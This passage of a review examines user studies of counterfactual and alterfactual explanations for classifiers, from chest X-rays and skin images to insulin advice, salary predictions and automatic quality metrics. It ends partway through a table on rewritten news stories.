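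Expertise can also make people overestimate how well they understand a classifier. When given no explanation, some trainees said they understood the classifier because its answer was correct, or because they assumed it compared the width of the heart with the width of the chest, as they would. Lay people would not have known this method, so they could not have assumed the classifier used it.

Singla and colleagues collected ratings of understanding but didn't ask the trainees for a second diagnosis after the explanations, so their results don't show whether the trainees got better at reading X-rays.

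### Right and wrong predictions

*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* comes closer to measuring reliance. Two radiologists looked at 240 X-rays. A classifier had reported one of six problems in each, and half of these reports were wrong. The radiologists saw each X-ray once with saliency maps and once with a counterfactual video, and rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

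The counterfactuals raised the radiologists' confidence by 0.15 points when the classifier was right (p = .01). They didn't make the radiologists more suspicious when it was wrong, as confidence then rose by 0.04 points (p = .57).

Even the 0.11-point difference between these two changes could easily be due to chance. The standard deviations were about 1, so with 240 ratings of each kind, the difference has a standard error of about 0.09. Results were better for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. But masses had the best results of the six problems and account for only 80 of the 480 pairs of ratings, so this result needs repeating.

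The two radiologists' comments show what an expert can learn from a video. One suspected that the classifier was detecting a pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung, from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Such a classifier might miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which introduced the method behind these videos, a radiologist found the videos more intuitive than the older displays but noticed that the classifier correctly reported some masses and missed some large ones.

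Explanations can also encourage doctors to accept an answer too readily. In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster and Mahmood (2024) gave 220 physicians correct or incorrect AI advice about chest X-rays, with explanations that either pointed to parts of the image or were more general. According to the Radiological Society of North America, radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the advice more quickly when the explanation pointed to parts of the image, whether or not the advice was right. These explanations weren't counterfactuals, but a video of a spot disappearing also directs attention to one part of an X-ray, so it could have the same effect.

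### Experts who interpret the classifier for others

Doctors can use altered images to inspect a classifier before anyone relies on it. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues had two dermatologists examine thousands of altered skin images for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. For each original, a generator made one version that the classifier rated more benign and one that it rated more malignant. Without knowing how the classifier had rated the two versions, the dermatologists said which looked more like melanoma and listed the differences.

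If the generator makes everything slightly smoother, someone who compares an altered image with the original may think that smooth skin affects the diagnosis. Comparing two altered images largely avoids this kind of mistake, because both would be smoother. DeGrave and colleagues also changed an earlier method, by Singla's group, to discourage the generator from altering attributes that don't affect the classifier's output.

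The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation in most pairs. In nearly every case the classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception was the classifier ModelDerm on close-up images taken with a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, a type of image it was not trained on. The dermatologists also found that classifiers responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, and these responses may be flaws.

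A lay person could have noticed that the surrounding skin had changed, but probably couldn't have judged whether this was a good reason to suspect melanoma. Even the dermatologists' counts depend on what they could see, so a subtle change that strongly affects a classifier might rarely appear in their notes. The study tested the classifiers, not whether its findings helped doctors treat patients.

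### Altered X-rays in medical training

Mohr, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, used altered X-rays to show trainees the same patient with another disease. The images come from a model of how disease changes an X-ray, so they are meant to teach medicine rather than explain a classifier.

The participants were 26 medical students and 16 doctors. In one task, they saw a real X-ray and chose which of two altered versions showed the same patient with a different, named diagnosis, such as healthy instead of pneumonia. They answered on a slider that gave 50% for the middle and 100% for the correct end, and their average score was 67.0%.

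Participants had already completed an ordinary diagnosis task on the same kind of slider. They scored 80.7% when choosing between a healthy chest and fluid around the lungs, but only 50.6% when choosing between a healthy chest and pneumonia. So some medical training doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret the second contrast, which Mertes and colleagues showed to lay people. Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, which is a reason for caution about studies that measure only confidence.

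In the second half of the diagnosis task, participants did worse on generated X-rays than on real ones. The generated images may have shown the diseases less clearly, in which case practising on them could teach the wrong signs. Participants did the diagnosis task before the one with altered pairs and never repeated it, so the study doesn't show whether the pairs would have improved or worsened their diagnoses.

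### Showing that a change makes no difference

A counterfactual X-ray with clear lungs can show that cloudiness matters to a classifier, but it can't rule out that the patient's age or a chest tube matters too. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022), in *Alterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a loan decision, where "If your income were higher, you would get the loan" doesn't rule out that skin colour also affected the decision. An alterfactual shows that the decision stays the same when the applicant's skin colour is changed.

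In symbols, the alterfactual for an input $x$ is

$$a = \arg\max_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') = M(x), \;\; d(x', B) = d(x, B)$$

where $M$ is the classifier and $B$ is its boundary between the classes. The change should be as large as possible, because a small change that makes no difference says little about larger ones.

The 2022 study tested the idea with an imaginary AI that detects forged historical documents. It classified a document as forged if it had 50 words or fewer, or if it had 51 to 150 words on light or medium parchment. The year did not affect the result. For a 40-word document on dark parchment from 150 BC, the counterfactual had 51 words and was otherwise the same. The alterfactual still had 40 words, but was on light parchment from AD 200.

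The 113 participants saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. Those who saw alterfactuals understood best which features mattered, scoring 0.89 standard deviations higher than those who saw counterfactuals and 0.82 higher than those who saw no explanation. The advantage came mainly from a better understanding of parchment colour, which matters only for some documents. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the AI's decisions.

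These comparisons are weaker than they look. Participants had to click a button to see an explanation, and Mertes and colleagues moved anyone who never clicked into the group without explanations. Judging by the reported statistics, this left only about 15 people with alterfactuals, 19 with counterfactuals and 11 with both, compared with 68 without explanations. The groups were also no longer random, and people who clicked may have been more careful than those who didn't.

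People who saw both kinds of explanation understood the features less well than those who saw only alterfactuals. Mertes and colleagues attribute this to information overload, as Zhang and Lim did when the saliency bar seemed to cancel the benefit of clips and cues. Seeing both did no harm in the later study of boots and sneakers. In that study, alterfactuals helped people make predictions but didn't improve their knowledge of the features, the reverse of the result for documents. Mertes and colleagues suggest this is because people already knew about shoes but not about the rules for forged documents. By that reasoning, alterfactual X-rays should help lay people more than radiologists, but nobody appears to have tested them on either group.

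Alterfactuals can mislead too, because two relevant changes can cancel out. The invented voice classifier adds loudness in decibels to ten times the speaking rate, so a clip at 66 decibels and 3 words per second is the same distance from the boundary as one at 76 decibels and 2 words per second. Someone shown this pair as an alterfactual would conclude that loudness and speaking rate don't matter, although the classifier uses only those two features. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged distance doesn't guarantee that only irrelevant features changed.

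Changing one suspect feature at a time avoids this. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a test for classifiers that may have learned to associate fluid around the lungs with the direction the X-ray was taken from. A generator changes the view and is meant to leave the disease the same. If the diagnosis changes, the classifier is probably using the view as a shortcut. Under the strongest bias, the diagnosis changed at a rate of 0.593. Adding X-rays with altered views to the training data reduced the rate to 0.115.

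## Tables of numbers: a feeding game and an insulin task

Someone comparing two X-rays has to find the difference before she can learn from it. In a table, she can read that a patient's glucose would have to fall from 170 to 150. If people still learn little from that kind of contrast, or learn something false, the reason can't be that the two examples looked alike.

### Feeding aliens

*Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) introduced a browser game for testing counterfactual examples. The player looks after a pack of aliens without knowing what they eat. On each turn she chooses up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a program calculates how much the pack grows or shrinks on that diet. After every second turn, the game can show her last two diets next to diets that would have done better. The program predicts a growth rate instead of a class, so a counterfactual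 example here is a similar diet with a better growth rate.

Like Peeky and Stretchy, the aliens are invented, so players have no prior knowledge of them. Kuhl and colleagues compared players who saw counterfactual diets with players who saw only their own past choices. They recruited 45 people for each of two experiments. In the first, the aliens' growth depended on three plants. Players without counterfactuals learned so little that the researchers made growth depend on only two plants in the second. Overall, players with counterfactuals did better in the game and found the feedback more usable.

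A player can also do well without understanding what the aliens need, because the counterfactual is a better diet that she can copy on her next turn. The size of her pack therefore measures how well she uses the feedback, not necessarily how much she has understood.

### The closest diet or one from the data

In another paper, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) compared two kinds of counterfactual diet. The program found both kinds by searching for the nearest diet with the desired growth, using a search like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. For one group of players, it could return any diet, which Kuhl and colleagues call "closest". For the other group, it could return only diets from the data it had learned from, which they call "plausible". The closest diets are counterfactual synthetics, and the plausible ones are counterfactual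 samples.

In this version of the game, more leaves of plant 2 made the pack grow faster, but only if the diet also included either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. The table gives an invented example of what a player might see.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's diet | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
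| Closest counterfactual | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Counterfactual from the data | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The closest counterfactual shows that the problem was one leaf too many of plant 4. The other diet would work equally well, but it changes four plants, so the player can't tell which change mattered.

Kuhl and colleagues expected people to learn more from the plausible diets, because they would repeatedly see items from the data and understand it better. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each started with 10 aliens and played 12 turns. After removing people who rushed, failed attention checks or kept giving the same answers, they had 40 players in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group.

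The result was the opposite of what the researchers expected. Players who saw the closest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs on turn 11 (p = .012) and turn 12 (p < .001). The groups did not differ significantly in pack size on any earlier turn, or in how quickly players chose.

The scoring may have exaggerated the gap. The program multiplied the pack by a growth rate of up to 2, so small leads could become very large. If two players' packs stay at 10 until they find the best diet, one on turn 7 and the other on turn 9, and then double every turn, the first player finishes with 640 aliens and the second with 160. A few successful players could therefore have a large effect on a group's average. For this reason, Kuhl and colleagues switched to adding or subtracting at most 10 aliens per turn in their later comparison against no explanation. Neither paper reports a repeat of the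 closest-versus-plausible comparison with the new scoring, and they say the result needs confirming in a larger study.

### Playing better without knowing why

After the game, players said which plants had mattered and which hadn't. Kuhl and colleagues scored each answer out of five, so someone guessing would average 2.5.

| | Closest | Plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that mattered | 2.85 | 3.21 |
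| Plants that did not matter | 3.13 | 3.18 |
| Feedback helped me increase the pack (out of 5) | 3.70 | 3.64 |

None of these differences was significant. But the plausible group did better than chance on the plants that mattered, while the closest group did not, even though it had the larger packs. Some players may have improved by copying the suggested diets, or by following a rough sense of what worked that they couldn't put into words. The players' ratings didn't indicate that one kind of feedback had led to better results than the other.

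Kuhl and colleagues offer several explanations for the closest group's success. One is that the closest diets were more plausible, by the philosopher David Lewis's standard that a plausible counterfactual comes from a world that differs as little as possible from the real one. Players may also have felt that they had only just missed a good diet, which can motivate people to improve, and larger changes may have been more tiring to compare. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A simpler one is that people learn more from a pair with a single difference than from a pair with several, as they do with Hammer's creatures, but then the closest group should have been better at naming the plants.

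### Why the result does not transfer to clips and photographs

In the feeding game, the smallest possible change to a diet is one leaf, and changes don't need to be larger to be noticed because the game displays them as numbers. By contrast, a change to a recording may be inaudible if it is only just large enough to alter a classifier's output. Kuhl and colleagues acknowledge this problem, warning that the closest counterfactuals can look like adversarial examples. People who correct a drawing by hand make larger changes than an algorithm would, and that may be the only way to make a change to a drawing visible.

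Realism also matters less in the game, because players can serve any combination of leaves. The program's full data contained every combination 100 times. Kuhl and colleagues kept only 10,922 rows, which cover at most a third of the combinations, so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The diets that happened to remain were no more natural than those removed. The experiment therefore compared small changes with larger ones and provides little evidence about whether realism helps. Limiting the search to real examples is more useful for voices and photographs, where it keeps out noise that no speaker or camera would produce.

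A table also spares the learner some work by separating the plants into named columns, much as Zhang and Lim's cue list separated loudness from pitch.

### Advice on insulin

The program in the feeding game is always right because its prediction determines what happens to the pack, but a real adviser makes mistakes. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (*Evaluating XAI*, 2021) tested explanations for an imaginary system that advises people with type 1 diabetes whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. The participants were healthy Dutch volunteers who imagined being patients. Each of the two experiments split 45 people into three groups, which got rules, examples or no explanation.

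A rule-based explanation gave the point at which the advice would change. For instance, the system advises a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. An example-based explanation described two past situations, both as similar as possible to the present one. If it is 8 degrees today, one example might be yesterday, when it was 7 degrees and the same advice proved correct. The other, the counterfactual example, might be a day two months ago, when it was 31 degrees and different advice proved correct.

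Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep or planned exercise. The table gives the factors that affected the dose. Three other factors, including mood, were only distractions.

| Factor | Dose | Correct rule | Rule used by the faulty system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | lower | over 1 unit | the same |
| Planned exercise | lower | over 17 minutes | over 20 minutes |
| Illness | lower | diarrhoea and nausea | the same |
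| Sleep | higher | under 6 hours | the same |
| Temperature | higher | over 26 °C | over 31 °C |
| Expected tension | higher | over 3 | over 4 |

The first experiment used the correct rules. Participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice, and two of the groups also saw explanations. All participants then saw 30 new situations without advice or explanations, predicted the advice for each, and picked the factor that had determined it.

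People who had studied rules were significantly better at picking the deciding factor than the other two groups. People who had studied examples did no better than those who had seen no explanation (p = .796). The group with no explanation already got nearly 70% right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. Several participants said it was hard to apply what they had learned to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held.

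The test may have been too easy to reveal much, because people can guess that exercise or alcohol matters. People may also need to see more than 18 situations before examples help them. A learner who sees one day at 7 degrees and another at 31 degrees can tell that the advice changes somewhere in between, but needs to see many more days to find out where.

### Following advice that is wrong

In the second experiment, the system used the faulty rules and was right 66.7% of the time. For instance, it did not count a 28-degree day as hot enough for a higher dose, although it was under the correct rule. Participants again practised on 18 situations, this time learning after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 decisions with the advice and any explanation in view, but without feedback.

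People followed the advice more often with examples (p < .001) or rules (p = .049) than with no explanation, but they did not make significantly more correct decisions. The result for rules is fragile because van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in that group, who had followed only a third of the advice, and this changed the outcome.

Following more advice from a system that is usually right ought to help, so it may seem odd that accuracy didn't rise. An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose that without explanations people follow 80% of the correct advice and 50% of the wrong advice. Two thirds of the advice is correct, so they follow 70% of it overall. They are right when they follow correct advice or reject wrong advice, which makes their accuracy

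$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 70\%$$

Now suppose that explanations raise the two rates to 90% and 70%. People then follow 83% of the advice, but their accuracy is still 70% (⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3), because accepting more bad advice cancels the gain from accepting more good advice.

van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow the advice even when it was wrong. They counted how often people followed the advice overall, without reporting wrong advice separately, so this is an inference from the rise in following and the lack of a clear rise in accuracy. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Accuracy was in fact highest with examples, though not significantly so. Still, the conclusion fits what happened when people judged bird labels, where photographs of the predicted species made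 them reject fewer wrong labels.

### How an example persuades without informing

The wording of the insulin examples helps explain their effect. They describe two past situations in which the system's advice turned out to be correct, so readers see only successes, whatever the quality of today's advice. After the experiment, participants said they valued the rules for being explicit, but felt that the examples inspired trust.

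Suppose it is 28 degrees and the system fails to advise a higher dose. It can find a similar day at 24 degrees when the same advice was right, and a day at 33 degrees when a higher dose was right. Both examples are true, but they fit the faulty rule as well as the correct one, because the two rules disagree only between 26 and 31 degrees. So although the examples make the system look reliable, they are no evidence that today's advice is right.

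A day at 28 degrees when the advice had failed would be far more useful, because the rules give different advice at that temperature. A system that uses only past successes as explanations would never show that day. Stating the faulty system's rule would at least show that its threshold is 31 degrees, and a person who knew the correct threshold could object. But participants had to work out the correct threshold from 18 practice decisions, which is perhaps why the rules didn't help them much either.

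### Reading too much into a counterfactual

People can also misunderstand an accurate explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for programs that predict whether someone is at high risk of a disease. The counterfactual explanation was that a person would have been predicted to be at low risk if her glucose had been 150 and her body mass index 30.

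For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, so the correct answer for the other was "impossible to infer". For the counterfactual, that statement was about whether the two listed features were the most important ones.

The features that a counterfactual example changes need not be the ones that affect the prediction most. Age, for example, could affect the prediction more than glucose does, but a program that looks for changes people can make, as this one did, would not change age.

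Only 53% of participants judged the first statement about the counterfactual correctly, and only 39% recognised that the explanation did not settle the second. Picking one of the three answers at random would be right 33% of the time. So many people could not work out what a counterfactual implied even when they could see the numbers, and most drew a conclusion it didn't support.

People were nevertheless least likely to read too much into counterfactuals. A chart of how the prediction changes with two features was much easier to understand, with 85% of people judging the first statement correctly, but they were less likely to notice what it left out. Xuan and colleagues conclude that an explanation that is easy to understand can mislead people more. Alternatively, people puzzled by the counterfactuals may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were unsure, and happened to be right. That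 would also fit the confidence ratings, because across the explanations, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't.

### The office plant and the higher salary

A more serious mistake is to treat a fact about the program as a fact about the world. If a program predicts a higher salary for people who own an office plant, buying one would change the prediction but not the salary. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether counterfactuals encourage this mistake.

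In the first experiment, 93 people imagined advising a friend called Tom, who wanted to earn more. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree, some seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, and some are more likely to result from a high salary, such as a penthouse apartment. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

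Participants rated, from 0 to 100, whether they would expect people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of a higher salary. The first question is about prediction and the second about causes. For example, someone could reasonably expect people who live in penthouses to earn more, but not recommend that Tom rent one to raise his salary.

People who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the factors than either other group (p < .001 for both). But they were no more likely than the group that saw only the prediction to expect the factors to go with a higher salary (p = .36). The counterfactuals seem to have changed people's ideas about what causes a high salary but not about what predicts one. The effect did not appear for the degree or for working in a particular sector, which people already tended to recommend.

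A recommendation is an indirect sign of a causal belief. Someone might tell Tom to buy a plant because it is cheap and can't hurt, even if she doubts it will work. But this was equally true for all three groups, so it doesn't explain why the counterfactuals made a difference. The explanations were also unusual, because Tešić and Hahn wrote them for an imaginary system in which any one of the nine factors could change the prediction on its own.

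In the second experiment, with 271 people, half of the groups also saw a note. For people who read counterfactuals, it stated that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations described those correlations, not what actually causes a higher salary. Without the note, counterfactuals again made people more willing to recommend the factors. With the note, people who read counterfactuals gave significantly lower recommendations (p = .01), no different from those of people who saw only the prediction.

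The note is a simple remedy, but participants saw it on its own page and again before they answered the questions. A single warning on an app's first screen might be much less effective. The note also doesn't identify the factors that do affect salaries, so it can stop people from drawing a false conclusion but still leave them not knowing what those factors are.

This confusion could not arise in the Alien Zoo, because the program's rule determined what happened in the aliens' world. A player who learned that fewer leaves of plant 4 improved the prediction had also learned how to feed the pack. Success in the game is therefore weak evidence that counterfactuals would teach people about salaries, diseases or emotions, where a program's rule may be wrong.

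### Feeling informed

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports the original blood-alcohol experiment, which other researchers later repeated with AI models in place of people. The 127 participants used a table of each driver's sex, weight, units of alcohol, drinking time and whether the stomach was full to judge whether the driver was over the legal limit. They practised on 40 drivers with feedback and then judged 40 more without it.

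During practice, one group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A second group read causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. The control group read only that he was over the limit.

| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
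| Satisfaction | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group judged significantly more drivers correctly than the control group, but the difference was fewer than two drivers in 40. It also scored higher than the causal group, though not significantly. Its members were clearly more satisfied than those in the causal group and trusted the app more, by about 0.8 standard deviations on each measure. Asking users to rate the two kinds of explanation would therefore exaggerate how much they differ in helping people judge drivers correctly.

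The counterfactual group was not significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group, so the ratings are not evidence that counterfactuals gave people false confidence. Causal explanations got the lowest ratings, even though the people who saw them were reasonably accurate. Warren and colleagues suggest that people found these explanations unsatisfying because, unlike counterfactuals, they give no new value to compare with the driver's own.

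People also found some columns of the table easier to use than others. With practice, participants in all groups improved on questions about sex and a full stomach, which each have two possible values. They did not improve on units, weight or drinking time. Warren and colleagues think the number of possible values may explain this, since drinking time had 60.

A counterfactual about a number can be easy to read but hard to learn from. Suppose John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. That result applies to his weight and the hours he spent drinking, and a heavier driver might be under the limit after 5 units. The counterfactual gives the learner one example of a driver under the limit, but how much a driver can drink and stay under it depends on four other columns in the table. She needs to know how those columns change the amount before she can judge the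 next driver.

In the insulin study, how well individuals felt they understood the system did not significantly correlate with how well they predicted its advice (r = −.007) or picked the deciding factor (r = .192). Felt and measured understanding did partly agree at the group level. People who studied rules felt they understood more than people given no explanations, and they were also better at picking the deciding factor.

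### Letting people steer

People might learn more if they could choose which counterfactuals to see. Someone who suspects that a feature is irrelevant could hold it fixed and check whether the program can still find a change that alters the prediction. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, a laboratory study in Karlsruhe with 64 students of technical subjects.

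The students had 30 minutes to work out how a classifier used five features, labelled A to E, to predict an outcome F. A, B and C affected the outcome. D and E were related to each other but did not affect it. The students could choose among ten cases and request ten counterfactuals for the current one as often as they liked.

The program divided each feature's change by that feature's range, multiplied the result by a weight, and looked for the counterfactual with the smallest total. In one group, the weights were fixed. In another, the program set them at random for each request and sometimes excluded a feature from the changes. In the third, students set the weights with sliders and could exclude features. Kölmel and colleagues expected the random settings to work best, because students would see varied counterfactuals without the effort of operating the sliders.

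| | Fixed | Random | Set by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Felt understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The groups did not differ significantly in understanding or satisfaction. Students with sliders explored about twice as much as students with fixed weights, counting the cases they opened and the counterfactuals they requested. But they found the task more demanding and frustrating, and felt they understood the classifier less, though their test scores were similar.

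Kölmel and colleagues suggest that the fixed group had an illusion of understanding, which people are prone to when they see little of how a system works. The sliders may have made the other students more aware of what they hadn't worked out. It is hard to say which group judged itself more accurately, because a rating of 4 out of 7 has no obvious equivalent on a ten-point test.

The test may have left little room for improvement. Students in every group scored more than 7 out of 10, and with only five features they could probably learn the essentials from any large set of counterfactuals. With just over 20 students per group, the study could also have missed a small benefit. Because every group saw counterfactuals, it can't show how much the students would have learned from the cases alone.

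Students who could exclude features left out about a third of them on average, compared with 14% under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues think the students did this to simplify the task. Excluding a feature is also a good experiment, because if the prediction can still change, that feature can't be the only one that matters. Students need to know this for the slider to help them. Kölmel and colleagues propose short hints about what each adjustment can test, but have not yet tried them.

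## Automatic quality scores compared with human ratings

Experiments with participants are slow and expensive, so researchers usually judge a new way of finding counterfactuals by scores that a program can calculate from the examples, such as proximity. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Felix Liedeker and colleagues at Bielefeld University tested whether people give higher ratings to examples with better scores. They found mostly weak relationships that varied between datasets.

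### Seven scores

The study used seven common scores.

| Score | What it measures | Usually considered better |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | number of features changed | lower |
| Proximity | total size of the changes | lower |
| Closeness | average distance from the counterfactual to its five nearest neighbours in the training data | lower |
| Oracle score | probability of the foil according to the classifier, times its probability according to a second classifier | higher |
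| Trust score | how much nearer the counterfactual is to real examples of its new class than to those of any other class | higher |
| Diversity | how unrelated the changed features are to each other | higher |
| Completeness | how much of the importance of the classifier's top five features belongs to features that changed | higher |

Closeness and the oracle score are two attempts to measure plausibility. The trust score has nothing to do with whether people trust the explanation.

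For an input $x$ and a counterfactual $x'$ with $d$ features, sparsity and proximity are

$$\text{Sparsity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}(x_i \neq x'_i) \qquad \text{Proximity} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |x_i - x'_i|$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for each feature that changed and 0 for each that didn't. Suppose that one counterfactual for a heart patient lowers her cholesterol by 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, and another lowers her cholesterol, blood pressure and heart rate by 0.1 each. The first has a sparsity of 1 and a proximity of 0.6, while the second has a sparsity of 3 and a proximity of 0.3. Each is better by one of the two scores.

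The trust score is a ratio of distances:

$$\text{Trust score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the average distance from the counterfactual to the three nearest real examples of its new class, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same average for the nearest other class. If a counterfactual patient is 0.8 from the nearest healthy patients and 1.2 from the nearest patients with heart disease, her trust score is 1.5. A counterfactual that has barely crossed the boundary may be about equally far from both groups and score about 1. A method can therefore improve its proximity while lowering its trust score.

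### What 167 people thought of 85 examples

Liedeker and colleagues trained classifiers on three public datasets to predict whether a mushroom was edible, which of seven weight categories a person belonged to, and whether a person had heart disease. A program looked for counterfactuals that were close to both the original and typical members of the foil class. It succeeded for fewer than half of the test cases in each dataset, and people rated only the counterfactuals it found.

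The 167 participants each saw 12 examples, four from each dataset. Every example was a table that compared the original with the counterfactual and highlighted the changes. Participants judged whether the classifier's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five answers tended to be correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined rating.

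| Dataset | Examples | Scores most clearly related to ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Weight categories | 30 | diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | none | not significant |
| All three | 85 | trust score | 0.31 |

Across all 85 examples, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the combined rating, and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The correlations for the other six scores were all between −0.1 and 0.1. Greater diversity went with higher ratings in one dataset and lower ratings in another, so a developer couldn't know in advance whether to aim for more or less diversity.

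Even some of the stronger correlations may be accidental. Seven scores, six ratings and three datasets give 126 correlations to test, and about six would pass the usual .05 threshold by chance.

The direction of the correlations is also unclear. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred mushroom examples with fewer and smaller changes, which is right if higher numbers mean better ratings. But participants answered on a scale from 1 for "Definitely Yes" to 4 for "Definitely No", and the published averages seem to use that scale without reversing it. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87. If higher numbers meant better ratings, people would have found these short tables hard to understand but fairly satisfying, which would be odd. If the correlations also use the unreversed scale, people preferred mushroom examples with more and larger changes. The strength of the correlations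 is the same either way.

### Why the scores might look worse than they are

With 25 or 30 examples per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations (about 0.5 or more). In a single dataset, it would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two-thirds of the time. Liedeker and colleagues accept this limitation because a score that is only weakly related to people's opinions would be a poor substitute for asking them.

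The examples also received very similar ratings. Their combined ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale, perhaps because they all came from one method. Some of that variation must be noise. If different people's ratings of the same example had a standard deviation of 0.7, averaging 24 of them, about the number each example received, would leave a random error of 0.14. That error would make up about 40% of the variance between examples, so a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.38.

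The researchers then tested whether the scores predict human ratings better in combination. They tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model and measured how well each model predicted the ratings of examples it had not learned from. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating. Linear models averaged −1.25, so their squared errors were more than twice as large as those from guessing the average. The best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.47.

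Random forests did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease examples, where one combination of three scores reached 0.33. But that was the best of 127 attempts, which averaged 0.07. Predictions got worse once a model used more than three or four scores.

Liedeker and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't measure what people care about, but the small number of examples could also explain it. Each model was trained on only 20 to 24 examples, and a model that uses seven scores can easily fit accidental patterns in so few. These results are a good reason not to use the scores in place of human ratings, but they don't prove that the scores contain no useful information.

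### When a closer example is no better

Taken together, the 85 examples give little reason to expect that people would like a method's counterfactuals any better if they were half as far from the originals, even though proximity would improve and a paper could report this as progress. The mushroom results suggest that distance might matter for that kind of data, but the direction of the effect is unclear.

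However, the study compared examples for different mushrooms and patients, rather than showing people a close and a distant counterfactual for the same case. Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022), in *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, came closer to this by using two methods. One, proposed by Wachter and colleagues, searches for the nearest counterfactual. The other, CARE, is also designed to keep the example similar to real data, change related features together, and respect limits such as never lowering a person's age.

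Of 135 people who saw both, 113 preferred CARE. The 66 who read about a student predicted to fail a course also rated CARE higher on every question about how practical the explanations were. The 69 who read about someone predicted to have a low income rated CARE higher only for the number and variety of its suggestions.

Spreitzer and colleagues noticed that the nearest counterfactual often changed only the person's age, making students younger and earners older. A two-year change gets the same proximity score in either direction, even though nobody can get younger.

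The comparison was not quite fair to the nearest-counterfactual method. Everyone saw CARE first, and CARE gave five suggestions while the other method gave one. People may have liked having a choice, regardless of how close the suggestions were to the original input.

### Rewritten news stories

A text can also be too similar to the original to be a good counterfactual. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) used language models to rewrite news stories so that a classifier would assign them to a different topic. Their method *iFlip*, introduced in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, checks each rewrite against the classifier and tries again, with feedback, if the topic hasn't changed. Two older methods, FIZLE and CGG, make a single attempt.

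Three people rated each method's rewrites of ten stories from 1 to 6 for completeness, satisfaction and feasibility. (The opening of their instructions lists understandability and cohesiveness instead of the last two, but the scales and results are for satisfaction and feasibility.) The table shows their satisfaction ratings beside two automatic scores from a larger test. The scores are ranges because the researchers tried each method with three language models.

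| Method | Similarity to the original (1 = same meaning) | Rewrites that changed the topic label | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 0.58–0.86 | 16–42% | 2.93 |
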